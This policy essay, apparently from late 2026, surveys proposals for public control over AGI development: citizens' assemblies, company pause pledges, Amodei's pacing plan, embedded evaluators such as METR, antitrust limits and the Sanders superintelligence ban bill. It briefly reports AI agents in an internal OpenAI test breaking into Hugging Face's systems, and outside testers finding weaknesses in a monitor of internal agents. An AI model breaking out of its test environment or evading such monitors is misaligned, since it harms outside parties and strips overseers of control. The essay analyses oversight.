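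Taiwan tested a faster format in 2024, when its digital ministry, then under Tang, invited randomly chosen people to an online assembly about deceptive content, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. Tang describes 44 virtual tables of ten people each. An AI system at each table showed transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Ideas advanced only if everyone at the table could accept them, which kept out the most drastic proposals. Later that year, Taiwan's parliament passed a law making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements.

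That filter worked well for a problem on which almost everyone was on the same side, but it might fail on AGI. If nine people at a table wanted a ban on superintelligence and one could not accept it, the ban would be dropped before anyone outside the table heard of it. The same would happen to a proposal to go ahead without limits. A rule meant to find common ground favours moderate changes over either of these.

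The campaign for more such assemblies has become better organised. The Citizens' Track on AI, which more than 30 organisations support, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several designs. Local groups could hold dialogues using a common framework and combine the findings in a global report. Alternatively, an expert body could pay existing assemblies to discuss AI, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects.

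Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, is the campaign's interim secretariat. *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (Connected by Data, 2026) records that organisers met in March 2026 to launch the campaign and planned a position paper by July and early contributions to the UN's consultation on AI governance. They published the paper in July and ran workshops in September in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign wants to give people a say and takes no position on a halt.

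In Britain, an assembly of stakeholders recommended that the government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Unlike the Swiss group, a permanent body could return to the question as AI changed.

### What the companies asked

OpenAI considered giving the public more say over AI policy than it did. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang, in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could make such decisions. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

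The same year, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed a representative sample of a thousand Americans. Tang took the early results to mean that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust a single set of values for everyone behind closed doors, according to another transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It found that they mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should act, and revised some passages where they disagreed.

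Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a publicly written constitution had a small but traceable effect. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting model was as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's own principles and less biased in some areas. Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of the models it sold. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself.

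Meta has run the largest live deliberations. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in its virtual reality platform. Two later forums on generative AI each drew more than 1,000 people, who discussed topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long Meta should keep their data.

None of these exercises gave people a say in whether the company should train a more capable model, how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable, or what should make it stop. A company could adopt every suggestion without changing its training schedule. The surveys of users also left out everyone who avoids AI. The methods seem adequate for harder questions, since anyone who can interview 81,000 people in a week about their hopes for AI could also ask them whether to build AGI. A company that asked and got an unwelcome answer would have to explain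 why it was going ahead.

### Deciding in time

Assemblies are slow, and the decisions that follow can take even longer. The French assembly on the end of life took about four months, and the lower house of parliament first approved a bill on assisted dying two years later. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, an assembly convened after the first sign of trouble would report too late.

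Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, because that requires speed, expertise and information that may be dangerous to share. An assembly can, however, set limits in advance on how officials may act in an emergency.

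To prepare for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, an assembly might decide that a company whose agents break into an outside system must suspend the work until a regulator finds the cause. The regulator could give that order within hours. A later assembly would review whether the order was justified and whether it lasted too long. This would work only if a legislature had given the regulator the power to act and the assembly had anticipated roughly the right kind of emergency.

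DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some delay as a benefit, since deliberation might slow things down just enough for people to reach safe and legitimate decisions. Deliberation does slow decisions, but it slows AI development only if the companies have to wait, as Harvard's biologists did.

AI can speed up parts of the process. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the British government used AI tools to sort responses from more than 100,000 people before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the resulting themes contributed to the Bletchley Declaration. But the respondents did not hear one another's arguments, so this was more like a large survey than an assembly.

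### Who briefs the members

People who start out knowing little about AI depend on whoever teaches them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. AI experts from government and industry would compile the material for their three-month training. Members would choose from a set of constitutions, some of them from frontier companies, rather than draft their own. Even a perfectly representative council of this kind might never hear a good argument for rejecting all the options.

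Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes a permanent global assembly with access to accurate and "appropriately vetted" information. Members would serve for no more than two or three years, which would limit the time anyone had to build influence over them. But whoever vetted the information would greatly influence their conclusions.

A mock trial like Cambridge's is a better format than a neutral textbook. Each side could choose its own witnesses and question the other's, and members could call anyone else they wanted. This would expose a one-sided briefing, but it would not reveal information that only the companies have. Critics of OpenAI, for example, cannot describe an unreleased model they have never seen. Embedded evaluators could testify about it if their contracts allowed them to speak without the company's approval.

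### Persuasion by AI

AI could be used to manipulate a referendum on AI. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026), a political scientist in Chile, describes an imaginary European country in 2029 where an AI model with hidden backers drafts a ballot initiative on mass deportation and organises the signatures in days. AI-generated personas posing as neighbours and retired soldiers argue for it in thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote. Altman worries that AI will make such votes cheaper and more frequent while weakening the public debate that makes them legitimate. He recommends watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms.

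The danger would be greatest in a close vote about AI itself, because the owners of the best persuasion tools would have the most at stake. An advertising campaign would not have to convince many people. In the Zwentendorf referendum, persuading one voter in 200 to switch sides would have reversed the result. Opponents of AI could use similar tools, but probably with less money and weaker models.

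Assembly members are harder to sway with mass propaganda, because they spend days in the same discussions and can ask experts whether a claim is true. But an assembly might have only 100 members, and someone who learned their names could study each one and tailor messages to that person's family, fears and debts. Organisers might therefore have to keep the names secret until after the vote. If an assembly uses AI facilitators, it should get them from someone other than the companies it is judging.

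### Recommendations that governments can ignore

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament, regulators or a referendum. The convention's 150 randomly selected members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. At their last session, the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

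Ireland did better by connecting an assembly to a referendum. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 citizens spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee studied their conclusions, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, about 18 months after the assembly began, two-thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly had helped shape the question, and the voters' answer became law. For AGI, an assembly could draft the conditions under which companies might train more capable models, and voters or legislators could accept or reject them.

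A global assembly would have no parliament or electorate to refer its conclusions to. Landemore expects an AI constitution to have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. Those penalties would hurt small countries most and the United States least, since its companies design most of the chips. Landemore also admits that many countries that accepted the Universal Declaration violate it daily. If superintelligence is a few years away, a norm that takes decades to gain influence would also come too late.

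DemocracyNext suggested in October 2026 that the European Union could give legal force to a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI. The EU could require companies to follow the assembly's decisions as a condition of selling AI in Europe. European legislators would need an unusual amount of trust to bind themselves to the decisions of people who are mostly not European, and they could repeal the law if they disliked a decision.

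The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the attention researchers give to random selection and deliberation, and calls instead for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Parties, unions and protest movements outlast an assembly and can punish a government that ignores its recommendations. The Irish assembly's recommendations, for example, had the backing of a campaign that had run for many years.

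### National votes on a global risk

Austrians voted against nuclear power in 1978, but their vote applied only to their own reactor. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl contaminated Austria more heavily than most of western Europe. An Austrian vote against AGI would protect the country even less, because a superintelligence in California or Hangzhou could reach Austria without being carried there by the wind, as the fallout was.

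A vote in the United States would be far more powerful, because most of the leading companies are there. But Americans would be deciding whether to accept the danger of AGI or give up its benefits on behalf of Indians and Nigerians, who would have no vote. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a global assembly could counterbalance national rivalry by informing and involving millions of people.

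A global assembly can represent everyone, but it lacks the power of national legislatures and referendums to bind companies. Governments could combine the two approaches by agreeing to put the assembly's recommendation to their own legislatures within a fixed time, without having to accept it. The US Congress, for example, could still reject it, but its members would have to vote publicly against the considered opinion of a sample of the people their decision affects.

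## How the AI companies have answered

No legislature or assembly has yet decided whether companies may build AGI, so the companies have set most of the existing stopping points themselves. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

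OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to meet this condition, and it has never announced that one has. The charter does not provide for the present situation, in which several companies are close together and each can consider itself the most responsible.

Later promises depended on what a company's own models could do. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. METR recommended such policies that year, and by February 2025 it had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds that they would set themselves.

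These promises have weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. The company now promises to publish regular reports on the risks, and to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

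OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development at the "critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out critical abilities in cybersecurity, and it kept releasing models. The framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI also decides whether they are.

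### Amodei's plan of September 2026

After Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, it began to argue for a slowdown that would include its rivals. Scientific American reported that the company would spend several months bringing governments, researchers and competitors together to determine whether a slowdown could work in practice. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

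In September, Amodei set out a plan for pacing. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
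2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to that step immediately. The other two steps depend on the first for verification. Access during training also matters. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough because they can be dangerous earlier, and the Hugging Face attack originated in an internal test.

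In a commentary on Amodei's essay, the educational technologist Stephen Downes doubted that the proposed measures address the risk it describes. Evaluators could hardly have read everything OpenAI's agents wrote to one another before the Hugging Face attack, but they might have noticed that the agents were not properly isolated.

### The November essay

In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

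The first reason is mainly an argument against a pause that excludes China, and Amodei has said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included it. The second is a reason to keep a pause short. His case against any pause therefore rests mostly on the third. He has promised to stop, but he has not named a test that would show he was wrong, whereas the 2023 scaling policy was at least an attempt to set one in advance.

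Instead of a pause, he proposes a law based on five principles, which Lifland quotes at length:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
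- Pacing rules would block models that reached certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The government could also block a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, so that officials could not make arbitrary decisions in secret. This is much more than executives had offered before. Whether it amounts to public authorisation depends on whether companies would need approval before training or could go ahead unless an official objected. In the second case, a slow or understaffed agency would in effect approve everything.

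Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the new law alone to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly better model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

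If a company finished a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait before its researchers could use each new model would leave them relying on the previous one about 16% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise that to two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would keep them always one generation behind. The effect on progress would depend on how much better each model was at research than the last.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident prompted the delay.

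Lifland modelled how far each measure would push back dangerous AI. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the leading companies follow them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Measure | Status | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed for the law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
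| 14-day wait | Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic's next model only | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They also assume every small improvement in a model triggers the wait, but a company that released ten modest updates, none of which counted as a significant advance, could avoid waiting.

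A six-week delay in pretraining could postpone dangerous AI by only three days because most of the work continues, including developing better algorithms and improving existing models. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it sets Anthropic back that much, even if Lifland is right that dangerous AI would arrive almost as soon. The delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so its value depends on how much progress Anthropic makes on them by January.

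Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be moving to the next stage as usual. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is harder to explain as routine. Embedded evaluators could help settle the question by checking whether the chips and data for the run were ready in November.

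Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power, but blocking a model requires judging whether its safeguards are adequate, and risk assessment is not yet good enough to settle disputes about that. He still wants the government to have the authority to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

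### Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind and Meta

Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once. According to Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026), he wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. But he seems to want something milder. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress will still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On that view, slower progress is a side effect of the safety work companies need to do.

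Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised to support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI has since committed to embedded evaluators. It also let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported on October 22. OpenAI released its next frontier models in November.

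Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk and Altman backed Amodei on the same day, so three chief executives were publicly calling for a global slowdown. Musk's support is weak evidence of what his company will do, because he signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI, a new competitor, less than four months later.

Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Google has not slowed its releases since. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), counted four new models in seven weeks that autumn. That does not prove that Google is ignoring the call for pacing, because a company can release several versions of one system while taking longer over the next. But the schedule would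 not reassure a rival that was thinking of slowing down.

Mark Zuckerberg has objected to a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. In October, a month after Amodei's essay, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model family so far. If Meta refused to join a voluntary agreement, it could catch up with the companies that slowed down, so those companies have a reason to prefer a law.

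### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, like price-fixing, and executives can go to prison for it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next training runs for six months, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to withhold better products.

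Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that companies and professions cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition.

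Competition authorities have good reasons to distrust agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. European law forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers' restraint harmed the public, whereas a slowdown in AI would be meant to protect it. A court would still need a legal basis for treating the two differently.

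The companies still have lawful options. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic did with its training run. They can share information about attacks and develop common safety tests. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government. Congress could order a slowdown or exempt an agreement to slow down from competition law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against competition claims over voluntary agreements that the government approves for national security, though nobody has tested whether it would cover an agreement to slow down AI development.

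Lehane said OpenAI would work with other frontier companies with or without government support. Without that support, competition law would probably let them agree on how to test a model but not on when to train one. This explains why Amodei asks for legislation, but it does not excuse a company from slowing down alone or from lobbying for a law that would slow everyone.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

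EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic announced the arrangement on October 15. Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the evaluators have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

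METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

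Critics attacked the plan before it began. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a company that invites its evaluators can also ask them to leave. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because governments require their presence and can impose heavy fines.

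Karpf also expected money to undermine the evaluators' independence. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators paid more by Anthropic's backers would depend on those backers. METR can now afford to compete for some people. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay roughly 175 people $400,000 each for a year if it spent the money on nothing else. But it could not match the eight-figure packages that AI companies offer their most sought-after engineers.

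Evaluators' friendships with AI company employees may be harder to deal with than pay. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Applying such a strict rule here might leave too few evaluators, because few people outside this small community have the skills to evaluate frontier models.

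METR's published work suggests that these ties have not kept it from publishing criticism. In May 2026, before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample and questions provided little evidence about the overall risk.

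In November it published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models had been low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A captured evaluator would probably not have published either review.

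The redactions are a more serious problem. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers speed up their work. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants the race to slow down, and METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing. But the redacted evidence concerned how much AI is accelerating AI research, which legislators would need to know to set a speed limit. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but for now the public has to trust METR's reading.

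Other evaluators have different weaknesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It also mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frontier models were too dangerous to sell would hurt its sales. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

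Karpf compared Amodei's scheme to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. The comparison fits Accenture (originally Arthur Andersen's consulting arm) better than METR, which took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators who use different methods produce results that nobody can compare, and that testing a model alone can miss what it will do when other software lets it act as an agent, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

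Karpf argues more broadly that Amodei wants the AI industry to regulate itself, and only in ways that suit Anthropic. The claim about self-regulation is too strong. In September Amodei called for governments to impose embedded evaluators on every frontier company, and by November he was proposing that officials should be able to block training runs. The claim that he wants only rules that suit Anthropic is more plausible, because a law requiring Anthropic's existing practices would cost its competitors more than it cost Anthropic. That advantage is a reason for legislators to consult people other than Amodei when they write such a law, though it would not make the law a bad one. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

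### Does the remedy fit the risk?

Amodei fears a catastrophe within a year, yet the measures Anthropic has adopted would delay dangerous AI by only days or weeks. He can answer that these measures are first steps and that the proposed law would go further. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In Mowshowitz's view, Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution are enough, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense.

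Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a Race to the Top, in which the company adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The method works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

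Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sets off two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks that when rivals copy both its practices and its speed, the gain in safety doesn't make up for the faster race. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

Dearnaley defends the strategy with a rough calculation, which assumes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. The chance is therefore 60% if Anthropic drops out, but averages 70% if Anthropic stays in and has an even chance of winning.

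But those figures leave out the acceleration that Amodei admits. If Anthropic's presence made everyone hurry, and that lowered both chances by 10 percentage points, the average would fall back to 60% and Anthropic would have gained nothing by competing. If it lowered them by more, competing would do harm. The disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz therefore depends largely on how much faster and less careful Anthropic makes its rivals, and neither has a measurement of that.

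Lifland thinks even a much better domestic policy might not be enough. He expects the necessary safety research to take far longer than the American lead over China will last, so he doubts that Amodei can make the risk very small without an international agreement.

### Resignations and dismissals

Some of the companies' own staff consider these measures inadequate. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Murphy reported. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. The two seem to disagree more about whether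 to keep working at a company that contributes to the danger than about the danger itself.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

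On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

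Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff share with visitors, even those it has invited. But the dispute bears on whether embedded evaluators can be effective, because much of what they learn will come from employees. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, giving the evaluator an office and a company laptop will not help much. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access could also protect employees who speak to them.

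The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged staff who care about safety to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The obvious objection is that the companies would then train the same models with fewer people working on safety and fewer who might warn the public. Bengio's advice would work better if many people followed it at once, since a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a whole team.

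Amodei's account of recruitment gives the advice some support. If rivals change their practices because a few candidates turn them down, they should also notice when experienced safety researchers quit. However, staff who leave one frontier company over safety have often joined another or started one. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and started a competitor.

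## How the US government and Congress have answered

Amodei's plan depends on Congress, as does any national rule that would bind a company against its will. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no limit on how capable AI may become. President Trump had accepted promises from the companies instead, and the White House wanted to stop states from setting their own rules.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

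Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas), who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the most far-reaching bill on September 3, 2026, and published its full text on September 23. Their announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The Sanders bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

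The first definition was wider three weeks earlier. In Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches people is AGI, so that wording would have banned AGI permanently. The later wording permits AGI until it exceeds people at most things, though a court would still have to decide whether to compare it with an average person or an expert.

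The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these characteristics, and one is enough to make a system illegal. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
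- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Work on other advanced systems would pause immediately. The sponsors define these as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure PauseAI uses. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would perform that many in about 12 days. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That condition concerns only the regulator, so the pause could end even if researchers had learned nothing new about alignment. The pause could also last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Senators could prolong the pause by delaying appointments in the same way, and a president could shorten it by filling the department with industry allies and having them write lax rules.

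After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A new board would give the department scientific and technical advice. The argument about consent supports prior approval from a body that answers to voters, and this approval process comes close to that. Reviewing plans matters most for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened before there was any release to approve.

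Violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The sponsors' summary also mentioned a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

The bill's ban on superintelligence has no conditions for lifting it, so a later Congress would have to repeal it. Under the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a scientific consensus and public support would be enough to end the prohibition. The bill at least makes clear that the decision would belong to Congress, whose members voters elect.

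Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

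### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

The list of precursors drew the sharpest criticism. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that AI already in use has some of the forbidden traits. Its best evidence was the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers by getting around restrictions and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list.

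The pause covers only development, but the precursor rule would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with one of the traits, even for internal use. A student who kept a downloaded model on a laptop might be breaking the law if the model could help with hacking. The deception trait could cover even more systems, because a model that can bluff at poker can deceive people. The precursor rule also doesn't expire with the pause, so a company could wait for the department to open and then find that its product was still illegal.

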